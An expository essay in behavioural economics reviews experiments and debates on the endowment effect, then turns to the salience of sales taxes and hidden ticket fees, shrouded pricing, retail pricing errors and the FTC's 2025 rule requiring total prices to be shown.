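In the standard model, willingness to pay and willingness to accept both measure how much money a mug is worth to a person, but an owner is slightly richer than a buyer because she already has the mug. Suppose a woman would pay 10 cents more for a mug if her income rose by $1,000. Being $6 richer should then raise her price by less than a tenth of a cent. In 1976 Robert Willig proved that the two prices must be close whenever such income effects are small.

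The model does allow a large gap between buying and selling prices for something valuable that has no good substitute, as Michael Hanemann showed in 1991. Suppose a woman's utility is her income multiplied by the hectares of woodland near her home. Her income is 100, there are ten hectares, and a developer wants to clear nine. She would pay up to 90 to prevent this, because an income of 10 with ten hectares is as good to her as an income of 100 with one. But if the developer had to buy her consent, she would ask for at least 900. Her income limits what she can pay but not what she can ask. She has made no mistake, and the gap would shrink if a park or a beach could replace the woods.

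The Cornell University bookstore sold its mugs for 6 dollars, so an owner who sold hers for more than that could buy another and keep the difference.

By 1990 researchers had reported many gaps between buying and selling prices that were too large for income effects to explain. Thaler had found that people wanted ten to a hundred times as much money to take on a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove the same risk. But many of these results came from hypothetical questions, and people used to haggling may overstate a selling price or understate a buying price out of habit.

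### The Cornell experiment

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, set out to remove these doubts. They began with a market for tokens, which nobody has a reason to grow attached to, among 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell. The experimenters told each student how much cash he or she could redeem a token for, between 25 cents and $8.75, and gave half the students a token. At each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell and the others marked whether they would buy, and the experimenters found the price at which supply equalled demand. The theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

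The experimenters then gave a Cornell mug to every other student, 22 in all, and ran the same kind of market. Because the seating decided who got a mug, owners and non-owners should have liked mugs equally on average. About half of the 22 people who valued a mug most would start without one, so 11 mugs should have changed hands. The students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs in four rounds, one of which the experimenters picked at random to count. The median owner asked more than twice what the median buyer offered, and practice did not narrow the gap. Over four such experiments, students made 91% of the predicted trades in tokens but only 31% of the predicted trades in mugs, pens and binoculars.

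The tokens are the best part of the design. If the students had misunderstood the form, bluffed out of habit or found trading a nuisance, they would have traded too few tokens as well.

Some early readers still suspected that students misstated their values to influence the price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler therefore ran a version with a randomly drawn price, so that nobody could gain by doing this. In two further experiments, they added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they preferred to receive a mug or the money.

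| Experiment | Median seller | Median chooser | Median buyer | Trades (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random price, 59 students | $5.75 | no such group | $2.25 | 6 (14.5) |
| Three groups, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 (12.5) |
| Three groups, mugs with price tags, 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 (19) |

A chooser and a seller face the same decision, since each will go home with either a mug or a sum of money. Neither is richer than the other, so an income effect can't explain why sellers valued the mug twice as much as choosers did.

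Loss aversion can explain why sellers asked for more than choosers did. A chooser compares two gains, while a seller weighs the loss of a mug against a gain of money. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated from gambles that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. If we ignore the slight curvature of the value function, that factor predicts a selling price of 2.25 × $3.12 = $7.02 in the second experiment, where sellers asked $7.12, and $7.88 in the third, where they asked $7.00. Buyers who felt the money they paid as a loss would offer less than choosers. They offered clearly less in the third experiment but hardly any less in the second, so most of the gap between buying and selling prices came from reluctance to sell.

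The effect also appeared without money. Knetsch had given one class a mug and later offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, while another class started with the chocolate and a third chose between the two. The mug was the final choice of 89% of those who began with it, 56% of those who chose freely and 10% of those who began with chocolate. In another test, pairs of students bargained face to face for as long as they liked. Of 35 pairs, 29 agreed on a price for a ticket worth more cash to one student than to the other, but only 7 agreed on a price for a chocolate bar, where chance alone should have led to 17 or 18 sales. These results matter for the Coase theorem, which holds that when bargaining is free, initial ownership should not affect who ends up with an item.

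Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that the effect is a basic feature of preferences and that experience would not remove it. They expected it when people sell things they bought to use and can't easily replace, such as Wimbledon tickets won in a ballot. Shopkeepers selling their stock should not show the effect, nor should owners who can buy an identical item for less than they are offered.

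### Wording, trading rules and training

Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues (1996), in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect*, thought that the words "buy" and "sell" might put people in a bargaining mood. They repeated the three-group design at the University of Arizona with neutral instructions, in which every participant chose between a mug and an amount of money. On average, people valued the mug at $5.36 if they already owned it, $3.88 if they were choosing between gaining the mug and gaining money, and $2.19 if they had to give up money they had already earned. The highest average was 2.45 times the lowest, compared with 3.61 times in the original experiments. Part of that drop may be because the students and mugs were different.

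Franciosi and colleagues also changed the trading rules. In the Cornell experiment, each student filled in a form once per round. In Arizona, participants watched the best unsuccessful bid and offer on a screen and could revise their own until the market closed, when all trades took place at one price. Each market had 12 mugs, so the standard theory predicts 6 trades. Over 11 markets, participants made 45 trades, 68% of the 66 predicted, and in three of the markets they made at least 6. The rules therefore explain much of the missing trade, but not all of it.

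By then, other experimenters had nearly eliminated the price gap. Jason Shogren and three co-authors ran repeated auctions for mugs in 1994, and Franciosi and colleagues report that in the last three of ten rounds the average selling price was only 5 to 8% above the average buying price. Franciosi and colleagues accepted this result but pointed out that small gaps can still block many trades. In one of their own token markets, if buyers in the last four successful pairs had bid slightly less and sellers had asked slightly more, trade would have fallen from six units to two, while the averages would have barely changed.

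In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made the most influential challenge to the endowment effect. They suspected that people misunderstand the random-price method. A participant who treats it like haggling will ask too much or offer too little, even though she would do best to state her true value. Plott and Zeiler explained the method with worked examples, gave participants paid practice with lotteries, and kept everyone's decisions anonymous. With these controls, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. The median buyer offered about 6 dollars and the median seller asked about 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they used procedures like those of 1990, the gap returned.

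The Cornell students handled tokens correctly, but that may not fully answer this objection, because each token's value was printed on the instructions and a student only had to copy it. Someone who is unsure what a mug is worth to her has more room to fall back on haggling habits.

Later studies have cast doubt on Plott and Zeiler's result. In 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used the same procedures and also found no clear gap for mugs, but they did find one for the lotteries in the practice rounds. Chapman, Dean and colleagues later calculated, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), that average selling prices for the five lotteries were 1.1 to 2.2 times average buying prices. Plott and Zeiler had not reported their own lottery results. They replied that the practice rounds were for teaching, with experimenters correcting mistakes, and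 so did not test preferences. That is a fair defence of their design, but if misunderstanding causes the gap, it is odd that the same people, using the same method, showed it for lotteries and not for mugs. In 2015 Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler followed Plott and Zeiler's procedures and reported that the gap for mugs did not disappear.

### Dealers, collectors and Indian shareholders

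Experience might remove the effect even if instructions don't. John List tested this in 2003 at a sports-card show in Florida. In return for filling in a survey, each of 148 people got one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia of similar value, chosen at random. List then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half would accept. About 45% of dealers did, but only about 23% of ordinary collectors. The collectors who traded most often behaved much like dealers.

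This result may arise because trading teaches people to let go of things, or because people who let go easily become traders. List retested many of the same collectors months later and found that those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. In later work he induced some randomly chosen collectors to trade more, and they also became less reluctant to swap. The dealers' behavior alone is weaker evidence against the endowment effect, because Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had never expected the effect in people who hold goods for resale. But in 2004 List reported that experienced traders at these shows also freely swapped mugs and chocolate bars, which they did not deal in.

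In 2018, Santosh Anagol, Vimal Balasubramaniam and Tarun Ramadorai reported a much more persistent effect in India. When small investors there applied for more shares in a new company than were on offer, a lottery decided who got them. Winners and losers had all wanted the shares, and once trading began they could sell or buy at the same market price, so the two groups should soon have held similar amounts. At the end of the first month, around 60% of winners held the shares, compared with about 1% of losers. A difference remained two years later. The gap was smaller among experienced investors, but it existed even among the most experienced.

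The results for List's collectors and the Indian investors both suggest that experience reduces the endowment effect. They differ in how much of the effect remains, perhaps because List asked people in person to decide, while the Indian investors could do nothing. Winners who did nothing kept their shares, and losers stayed without them. Anagol and his co-authors doubted that inertia explained their result, because the gap between winners and losers was also large among investors who were trading other shares. But an investor can trade actively and still give no thought to one small holding.

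The Indian result is also hard to reconcile with the 1990 account. Most people hold shares to sell them eventually, and one share in a company is a perfect substitute for another. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect under these conditions.

Years of experience at high stakes seems to have made professional fund managers better at buying shares but not at selling them. *Behavioral Economics Anomalies* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Thaler and the economist Alex Imas, describes a study that compared the trades of large institutional investors with random alternatives. The shares managers bought did better than others they could have bought, but they would have gained by picking which shares in their portfolios to sell at random. They tended to sell shares with extreme past returns, and among those the ones they had held for the shortest time, which were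 often their best ideas. Thaler and Imas suggest that managers pay much less attention to selling than to buying.

### Loss aversion under test

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who are more loss-averse should show a larger gap between selling and buying prices. Chapman and colleagues tested this with 4,000 American adults from representative samples. They used lottery tickets instead of mugs because a person might dislike losing money and losing mugs to different degrees. A weak link between loss aversion for money and the endowment effect for mugs would then be little evidence against this explanation.

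A typical ticket gave an even chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing. Each participant named both a selling price and a buying price, in questions placed far apart in the survey. The endowment effect replicated clearly. Across all the tickets, the average selling price was 90% of the expected payout and the average buying price was 68%, or about $4.50 and $3.40 for a ticket with an expected payout of $5. About 58% of participants named a higher selling price than buying price, 12% named equal prices, and 30% named a lower selling price.

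Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways, all based on gambles with possible gains and losses. On two measures, loss aversion had almost no relationship with the gap between buying and selling prices. On the third, more loss-averse people showed a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Of 150 combinations of measures and subgroups, only 6 had a positive relationship that was statistically significant at the 10% level, while 20 had a significant negative one.

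Selling and buying prices were also nearly unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. In the standard model the correlation should be close to 1, because a person who values a ticket highly should both ask and offer a lot for it. Careless answers can't explain the result, because people who asked a high price for one ticket usually asked a high price for the other, and the same was true of their offers.

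However, earlier work with students at Brown University and a German study that used a physical object both found that more loss-averse people had larger gaps between their buying and selling prices. Chapman and colleagues saw hints of the same pattern in people with the top 5 to 10% of scores on a short intelligence test and among students at the University of Pittsburgh. Loss aversion may therefore explain part of the gap in the kind of people who usually take part in university experiments, but it does not seem to explain the gap in the general population.

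Loss aversion was appealing because one number, estimated from gambles, also predicted the price of a mug. A defender could say that owners' aversion to losing mugs and tickets is unrelated to gambles, but "loss aversion" would then just be another name for the gap between buying and selling prices.

Chapman and colleagues think caution is a better explanation. A man who is unsure whether a ticket is worth $4 or $6 to him will, to be safe, refuse to sell it for less than $6 or buy it for more than $4. This caution produces a gap between buying and selling prices in anyone who is unsure of an item's value, whether or not they mind losses in gambles. It would also help explain why practice and clear instructions matter, since they may make people less unsure.

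Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, propose that people are trying to avoid a bad deal. They gave some students at the University of Warwick a water bottle that the campus shop sold for £6.99. Owners asked a median of £4.00 and buyers offered £1.00. When asked what water bottles cost in general, both groups gave almost the same answers, so ownership had not changed what people thought about prices. In a further experiment, owners' asking prices were close to what they believed an item of that quality should cost, while buyers offered much less. Achtypi and colleagues also describe an earlier study by other researchers that fits this explanation well. Raising the price tag on some candy from $1.49 to $4.00 increased the average selling price from $1.58 to $2.88 but the average buying price only from $1.20 to $1.54.

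This explanation makes both sides look more sensible. A student who doesn't need a water bottle offers little, and an owner who knows what bottles cost refuses to sell hers cheaply. Their behavior still departs from the standard model, in which a shop price should matter only to someone who plans to replace or resell the bottle. The explanation also has trouble with the choosers in the 1990 experiments, who could see the same mugs as the owners and, in one experiment, the same price tags, yet settled for half as much money. If beliefs about prices are the cause, owning a mug must make people think like traders in a way that being a chooser does not.

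If owning a mug makes it more valuable to its owner, few mugs should change hands and nothing has gone wrong, but if caution or misplaced haggling keeps buyers and sellers apart, they are missing trades that would benefit both. Economists also have to choose between buying and selling prices when they value something. A. Myrick Freeman advised in his 1979 book on the benefits of environmental improvement that this made little difference in practice. But with a correlation of −0.1 between the two prices, the choice could change both how much people appear to value something and who appears to value it most.

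### Experts, high stakes and the price of Palm

Economists have often replied to such experiments that mugs are trivial and that experts with real money at stake will not make the same errors. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, respond with examples from business. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed that the drilling sites it won at auction usually held less oil than it had hoped. Suppose a site is worth 100 million dollars and five companies estimate its value at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 million. The estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate will probably win, and it will lose money unless it bids well below that estimate. Rational bidders would allow for this "winner's curse". Thaler and Imas say that the oil companies did not, and that publishers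 and sports teams have since made the same error.

The stock market is a harder test, because traders there can profit from other people's mistakes. If an asset sells at two prices, traders can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. Enough of this trading, known as arbitrage, should bring the prices together. Usually nobody can prove that a share price is wrong, because nobody knows what the company will earn, but in March 2000 the prices of 3Com and Palm made it possible to prove a pricing error.

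3Com owned Palm, which made a popular handheld computer. It sold a small part of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders about six months later, at roughly 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, whatever anyone thought of Palm's prospects. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm stood at $95 and 3Com at $82. At the exact ratio of 1.525, the Palm shares due to the holder of each 3Com share were worth about $145. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, although it was profitable and 3Com held about $10 a share in cash.

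In theory, a trader could have profited easily by buying one 3Com share for $82, borrowing 1.525 Palm shares and selling them for $145. She would have kept the $63 difference. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, she would have used them to repay the loan, and she would still have owned a share in the rest of 3Com.

Palm shares were difficult to borrow. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, so they first have to find an owner willing to lend. Only about 5% of Palm's shares were held outside 3Com, and few of those holders were lending. In a 2003 article, Owen Lamont and Thaler used option prices to work out the cost of betting against Palm. Two weeks after the sale, a trader could in effect sell Palm short through options for about $39, when the shares cost about $55. The price available to arbitrageurs was much closer to making sense than the quoted share price. As more shares became available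 to borrow, the gap narrowed, and after about two months the value of the rest of 3Com was positive again.

Short sellers also risk running out of money. A trader who had sold Palm at $95 and then saw it return to its first-day high of $165 would have lost $70 a share on paper, and her broker would have asked for more cash. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Imas stresses that nobody knows when a wrong price will correct itself, and that it could take decades. This is a serious danger with a share that merely looks too expensive, but it was less of one with Palm because 3Com had announced roughly when it would hand over the shares.

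These obstacles explain why arbitrageurs did not close the gap, but not why anyone bought Palm at $95. An investor who wanted Palm shares could have paid less and got more by buying 3Com instead, without borrowing anything. Some buyers may have planned to resell within hours, but they needed someone else to make the mistake of buying at that price. A lot of money was at stake, since the newly issued Palm shares were worth more than $2.5 billion at $95 each.

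Thaler and Imas separate two claims that economists often make together: that investors can hardly ever beat the market, and that prices are right. They accept the first as roughly true. Palm is consistent with it, since the mispricing was obvious and still hard to profit from. But Palm also shows that prices are not always right. One carve-out can't show how often prices are wrong when simple arithmetic doesn't reveal the error. Thaler and Imas say visible violations remain common, and mention that shares in the chipmaker TSMC sell at substantially different prices in Taiwan and New York.

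### Which findings have held up

Thaler and Imas have also repeated the main experiment behind each chapter of their 2025 book *The Winner's Curse*, an update of Thaler's 1992 book. According to Markus' Academy, they found that all of the original anomalies hold, including the endowment effect and people's tendency to prefer one gamble but put a higher price on another. They think behavioural economics largely avoided psychology's failed replications because it adopted the practices of experimental economists, who publish their instructions and data and usually repeat an earlier result before adding to it. Thaler is judging his own work, but he and Imas have put their materials online, and Chapman and colleagues independently confirmed the endowment effect in a much broader group than the original students.

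The explanations have done less well than the findings. In a January 2025 lecture, *Behavioral Finance at 40*, Nicholas Barberis of Yale listed limits of arbitrage, mistaken beliefs and prospect theory among the major frameworks for explaining asset prices (Barberis, 2025). But he said that researchers increasingly see loss aversion and probability weighting as convenient summaries of behaviour that has deeper causes, such as limited memory and attention or uncertainty about the right choice. A working paper with the same title followed that October (Barberis, 2026). In the lecture, he expected economists to keep using prospect theory in some models because it is easier to work with, much as Friedman would have advised. He also thought that, under the newer view, investors who overpay for volatile shares with a small chance of a huge gain are making more of a mistake than economists had supposed.

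## Taxes and fees left off the price tag

It is hard to prove that someone overpaid for a share or asked too much for a mug, because that depends on what the thing is worth to them. Sales taxes and booking fees allow a cleaner test. Where the sales tax is 7%, a shopper who buys a $5 deodorant pays $5.35 at the till, whether or not she thought about the tax when she picked it up.

The standard model assumes that shoppers take into account taxes and fees left off the price tag. If x(p, t) is the quantity people buy at a posted price p with a tax t added at the till, then x(p, t) = x(p + t, 0). A dollar of tax or fee should cut sales exactly as much as a dollar added to the price, wherever the shop displays it.

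### Extra tags in a Californian supermarket

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tested the effect of showing sales tax on shelf tags at a supermarket in Northern California, where shelf prices left out a tax of 7.375%. For three weeks in early 2006, they attached a second tag below the price tag of every cosmetic, hair accessory and deodorant, about 750 products. The new tag repeated the original price in the same typeface and added the tax and the total. The chain's managers expected the tags to hurt sales, so they asked for a short experiment on products that were not big sellers.

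Shoppers could have worked out for themselves everything on the tags, so in the standard model sales should not have changed. But weekly sales in the average tagged category, such as lipsticks or roll-on deodorants, fell by 1.30 items compared with the previous year or so, while sales of untagged toiletries in the same aisles, such as toothpaste, rose by 0.84 items. Chetty and his co-authors also checked two similar stores in nearby cities that had no added tags. Sales of the same cosmetics and deodorants there rose by 0.06 items relative to other toiletries. Together, these comparisons suggest that the tags cut sales by 2.20 items a week, or 7.6%.

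In these categories a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have cut them by 11.7%. Merely displaying the tax therefore did about 65% of the damage that a price rise of the same size would have done. The other 35% is the part of the tax that shoppers had already been taking into account. Chetty and colleagues call this share θ:

θ = (fall in demand caused by a tax) / (fall in demand caused by an equal rise in the posted price)

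θ is 1 if buyers treat the tax like any other part of the price and 0 if they ignore it. In the supermarket, θ was 1 − 7.6/(1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35, meaning buyers responded to the tax 35% as strongly as to an equal increase in the price. Economists have since estimated the same ratio for other costs that buyers pay after the purchase, such as fuel for a car.

Customers apparently knew about the tax but did not think of it while they were choosing. Of 91 customers questioned on their way into the store, three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable. Sales also returned to normal once the extra tags were gone.

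The experiment was small, though. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if other stores, weeks and groups of products had received the tags, 7% of these comparisons showed a fall in sales at least as large. Putting 750 new tags on half an aisle may also have deterred some shoppers, regardless of what was printed on them.

### Two taxes on beer

Chetty and his co-authors therefore studied beer, which most American states tax twice. Wholesalers pay an excise tax, which is included in the posted price, and shops add sales tax at the till. Between 1970 and 2003 states changed their beer excise taxes 131 times and their sales taxes 153 times, and the two rarely moved together.

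On average across several estimates, a 1% rise in the total price cut beer drinking by 0.84% if it came from the excise tax and by only 0.03% if it came from the sales tax. A sales tax also raises the price of things people might buy instead of beer. Adjusting for that raises the second figure to 0.05%, so θ, the ratio of the sales-tax response to the excise-tax response, is 0.06. The gap was still there after three years, so drinkers were not just slow to learn about new tax rates.

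I would not read much into the difference between the θ of 0.06 for beer and 0.35 for the supermarket, because the largest estimate of the sales tax effect on beer implies a θ of nearly 0.4.

 

A later experiment had a similar result. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones had 2,998 people shop online for household goods under taxes that varied in size and visibility. On average, shoppers reacted to ordinary sales taxes as if the taxes were about a quarter of their real size.

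A defender of rational choice can reply that ignoring a small tax costs shoppers very little. In an example from Chetty and his co-authors, someone spends $1,000 on a taxed good and overlooks a 10% tax. She buys about $100 worth too much, but she still enjoys the extra goods, so she ends up only about $5 worse off. If the arithmetic is more trouble to her than that, she is right to skip it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found some support for this view, since attention nearly doubled when they tripled the tax. But the reply justifies shoppers' behavior better than it justifies the standard formulas for the effects of a tax, which all set θ to 1 regardless of why people overlook the tax.

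### Who pays a tax that buyers overlook

Suppose a town's shops sell 100 umbrellas a week at 10 dollars each. Customers would buy 10 fewer for each dollar added to the price, and shops would stock 10 fewer for each dollar less they received. The town then adds a 1-dollar tax at the till.

If buyers notice the whole $1 tax, they want only 90 umbrellas at the old price, and 10 go unsold. Each 10-cent price cut closes this gap by 2, because buyers want one more umbrella and shops stock one fewer. The price falls by 50 cents, so buyers and shops each bear half the tax. If buyers notice only 35% of the tax, they want just 3.5 fewer umbrellas at the old price. A price cut of 17.5 cents closes that gap, so shops bear 17.5 cents of the tax and buyers bear 82.5 cents.

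Contrary to the textbook account, it matters here whether the law collects a tax from the shop or from the customer, because a shop that owes the tax itself will usually include it in the posted price, where customers see it.

Inattention also reduces the town's loss from the tax, not counting the tax money, which the town can spend. With full attention, sales fall by five umbrellas a week. Those umbrellas were worth up to a dollar more to their buyers than they cost to supply, or 50 cents more on average, so the loss is $2.50. With 35% attention, sales fall by only 1.75 umbrellas, each worth at most 35 cents more than it cost to supply, so the loss is 31 cents. The loss is proportional to the square of θ, so at 35% attention it is about 12% of what it would be with full attention.

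Buyers still have to find the money for a hidden tax elsewhere in their budgets, however attractive the tax might look to a finance minister. Someone who overlooks the tax on a car may buy the same car as before and then have too little left for food, so she has spent her income badly even though car sales haven't changed.

People also differ in how much of a tax they notice, and Taubinsky and Rees-Jones show that these differences can add a great deal to the tax's cost. If half the umbrella buyers ignored the tax and the other half noticed 70% of it, average attention would still be 35%, and the shops would sell just as many umbrellas. But some buyers would value their umbrellas less than some of the people who went without, which would raise the weekly loss from 31 cents to 92 cents.

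These calculations require a measure of what an umbrella is worth to someone who chooses badly. Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose well when the posted price includes everything, so they apply revealed preference to those choices and discard the rest. The same step was contentious for gambles, because someone might really prefer to give small chances extra weight, but few people would say they prefer to be surprised by extra charges at the till.

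### Ticket fees at the start or at the end

Companies decide where to show their own fees. StubHub, an American ticket resale website, charged buyers about 15% on top of the seller's price. From January 2014 it included this fee in the first price that people saw. Then, for less than two weeks in August 2015, it hid the fee until checkout for a random half of its US visitors.

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with several million people. Those who saw the fee late were 14% more likely to buy a ticket than those who saw it upfront, and as a group they spent 21% more. Among people who bought something, the late-fee group spent 5% more each, mostly on better seats, and clearly favoured the first four rows. A percentage fee that adds $15 to a $100 seat adds $45 to a $300 seat, so hiding it makes the price gap between them look $30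 smaller. Blake and his colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to such upgrades.

Many buyers seem not to have expected the fee. Visitors who couldn't see it were 19% more likely to click on a ticket but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they saw the full total. Fewer than a quarter of them went back to look for a cheaper seat. Experience with the site helped only a little, since hiding the fee still raised spending by 15% among people with at least ten recent visits.

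In September 2015 StubHub began hiding the fee from everyone. People whose fees had already been hidden during the experiment then spent as much as people encountering hidden fees for the first time, so they had apparently not learned to allow for them. Sellers responded by listing relatively more front-row seats.

By contrast, a German study by Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt, Mats Köster and Matthias Sutter found no change in total sales when a cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. Among over 34,000 customers, more started to buy, but more also dropped out at the end. Buyers can back out just as easily on StubHub, so the ease of backing out can't fully explain the different result. Another possible reason is that a person buying a seat for one film has fewer prices to compare than a fan looking through hundreds of seats.

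The StubHub figures cover only one website. Some visitors who saw the full price may have left for a rival that hid its fees, in which case part of the 14% was business won from competitors. The figures measure how much one company gains by hiding a fee, and probably overstate how much hidden fees increase total ticket sales.

### Why a rival may keep quiet about the price of ink

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why hidden charges can survive despite economists' standard argument that a rival will expose them and take the customers. If all buyers were rational, no rival would need to expose the charges, because buyers would assume that a company hiding a price was charging a high one.

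Gabaix and Laibson work through their argument with a hotel, but it also applies to inkjet printers, another of their examples. Over a printer's life, the ink cost ten times as much as the machine, and only 3% of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

Suppose a printer costs 100 dollars to make and its ink costs nothing to make. A buyer who gives no thought to ink will later spend 60 dollars on it. A careful buyer can avoid this expense by printing in draft mode and doing big jobs elsewhere, but she would pay 30 dollars to be spared the inconvenience.

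If nobody thinks about ink, competition drives the price of the printer down to 40 dollars, because each company expects to make another 60 on ink. A new company could sell its printer for 100 dollars with free ink, and advertise what its rivals charge for ink. People who see the advertisement learn that the 40-dollar printer will really cost them 100, but they also learn to avoid the ink. They can buy the 40-dollar printer, put up with 30 dollars' worth of nuisance, and be better off than with the new company's offer. The advertisement hurts the rivals and helps the public but wins the new company no customers, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

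As more buyers become careful, companies earn less from ink and have to charge more for the printer. The table gives the cost of a printer and its ink, including the nuisance.

| Buyers who overlook ink | Price of printer | Cost if you overlook ink | Cost if you are careful | Honest deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 | $100 | $70 | $100 |
| 75% | $55 | $115 | $85 | $100 |
| 50% | $70 | $130 | $100 | $100 |
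| 25% | $85 | $145 | $115 | $100 |

When more than half of buyers overlook the cost of ink, careful buyers get their best deal from companies that hide its price, and careless buyers fund that deal. Hiding the price also wastes effort, because careful buyers spend effort worth 30 dollars to avoid buying ink that costs nothing to make. Once fewer than half of buyers overlook the cost, careful buyers prefer companies that state the ink price openly, and hiding it is no longer profitable. Companies would then openly charge 70 dollars for the printer and 30 dollars for ink, which is just low enough that nobody bothers to avoid buying it.

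The threshold is the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge, here 30/60. Competition therefore works better when few buyers are careless, or when avoiding the charge costs nearly as much as paying it.

It also works better when people learn quickly. Suppose buyers pay for the ink in four instalments of 15 dollars and catch on after the first. The company can then cut the printer's price by at most 15 dollars. A careful buyer would pay at least 85 dollars and put up with 30 dollars' worth of inconvenience, so she would take the honest deal. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies invent new charges.

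A compulsory ticket fee differs slightly because even a careful buyer can't avoid it. Informed buyers pay the same total whether a website shows the fee at the start or at the end, but a website that shows it at the start loses the buyers who compare only the first price they see. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2026), who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says this happened to StubHub, whose early attempt at showing full prices put it at such a disadvantage that it "quickly abandoned the practice". By the dates Blake and his co-authors give, the attempt lasted about twenty months.

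### Shops that set the wrong prices

Like buyers, sellers make mistakes about prices. This matters for Friedman's argument that firms behave as if they maximised profit because those that don't will close.

A shop that wants the highest profit should charge more where customers care less about price. If a 1% price rise cuts its sales of an item by ε%, the most profitable price is the item's cost multiplied by ε/(ε − 1). A jar of sauce that costs a chain $2 should sell for $3 in a town where ε is 3, and for $4 in a town where ε is 2. Yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, despite large differences in customers and competition. They estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year. In an earlier version of the study,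 they estimated the loss at 7 to 9% of profits, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018).

When DellaVigna and Gentzkow looked for reasons for uniform pricing, people in the industry often mentioned managerial inertia and worries about the brand's image. Protecting the brand might be a sound business reason, since customers may resent a chain that charges them more than people in the next town. Local demand is also hard to measure, so chains may be giving up some of the lost profit to avoid other mistakes. But uniform pricing may considerably raise what poorer households pay relative to richer ones.

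Prices ending in 99 are stronger evidence of a mistake, because shops are clearly trying to exploit a customer habit but misjudge its strength. Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *More than a Penny's Worth*, studied 3,500 products at 25 US chains. When a price rose by one cent from a 99 ending, say from $4.99 to $5.00, customers reacted as if it had risen by more than 20 cents. A shop charging $5.09 could therefore cut its price by 10 cents and gain as many sales as would normally come from a cut of nearly 30 cents, so it should rarely set a price just above a whole dollar.

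Shops use many prices ending in 99, but fewer than customers' behavior would justify. In a 2019 draft, Strulov-Shlain estimated that customers react to a one-cent rise from a 99 ending as if it were 15 to 25 cents, while shops set prices as if customers saw it as 1.5 to 3 cents, according to Chicago Booth Review. Marginal Revolution's *Why do so many prices end with 99 cents?* (2023) quotes his estimate that shops lose 1 to 4% of potential gross profit as a result.

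Losses on this scale will not close a shop if its competitors make the same mistake. As with Becker's random shoppers, a market of such firms can look orderly even if no one in it has found the best choice. But firms can learn to price better. When a reform in Israel eliminated prices ending in 99, many stores at first set poor prices. Within a year, 65% of them used prices ending in 90, compared with 45% that had used 99 before, and they lost less profit to bad pricing, according to Chicago Booth's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing*.

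### The 2025 rule on total prices

If a company loses customers by pricing honestly, a law can help by requiring every company to do so at the same time. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), published in January, took effect on 12 May. It requires anyone who shows a price for a live-event ticket or a short stay in a hotel or rented home to show the total, including all compulsory fees, more prominently than any other price. The rule does not limit the fees themselves, and sellers may still leave government taxes out of the advertised total. The FTC first proposed to cover every industry, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees Rule* (2025) notes, but the final rule excludes other industries, such as printing and banking.

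The FTC's economic case rested heavily on time saved. When it announced the rule, it estimated that buyers would spend up to 53 million fewer hours a year finding out total prices, a saving worth more than $11 billion over a decade. The StubHub experiment supports this idea, since visitors who saw fees late were 56% more likely to look at more than one ticket. But the estimate covers only time, so it leaves out the loss people avoid when they no longer buy a seat they would have turned down at its full price. Chetty and his co-authors showed how to calculate that loss.

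StubHub was one of the first companies to face action under the rule. The FTC's *StubHub Complaint* alleges that the company delayed showing full prices for American football tickets because the release of the league's schedule, one of the site's busiest times of the year, was approaching. It also alleges that StubHub knew the delay would give it an edge over competitors. According to the FTC, StubHub agreed in April 2026 to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets from 12 to 14 May 2025.

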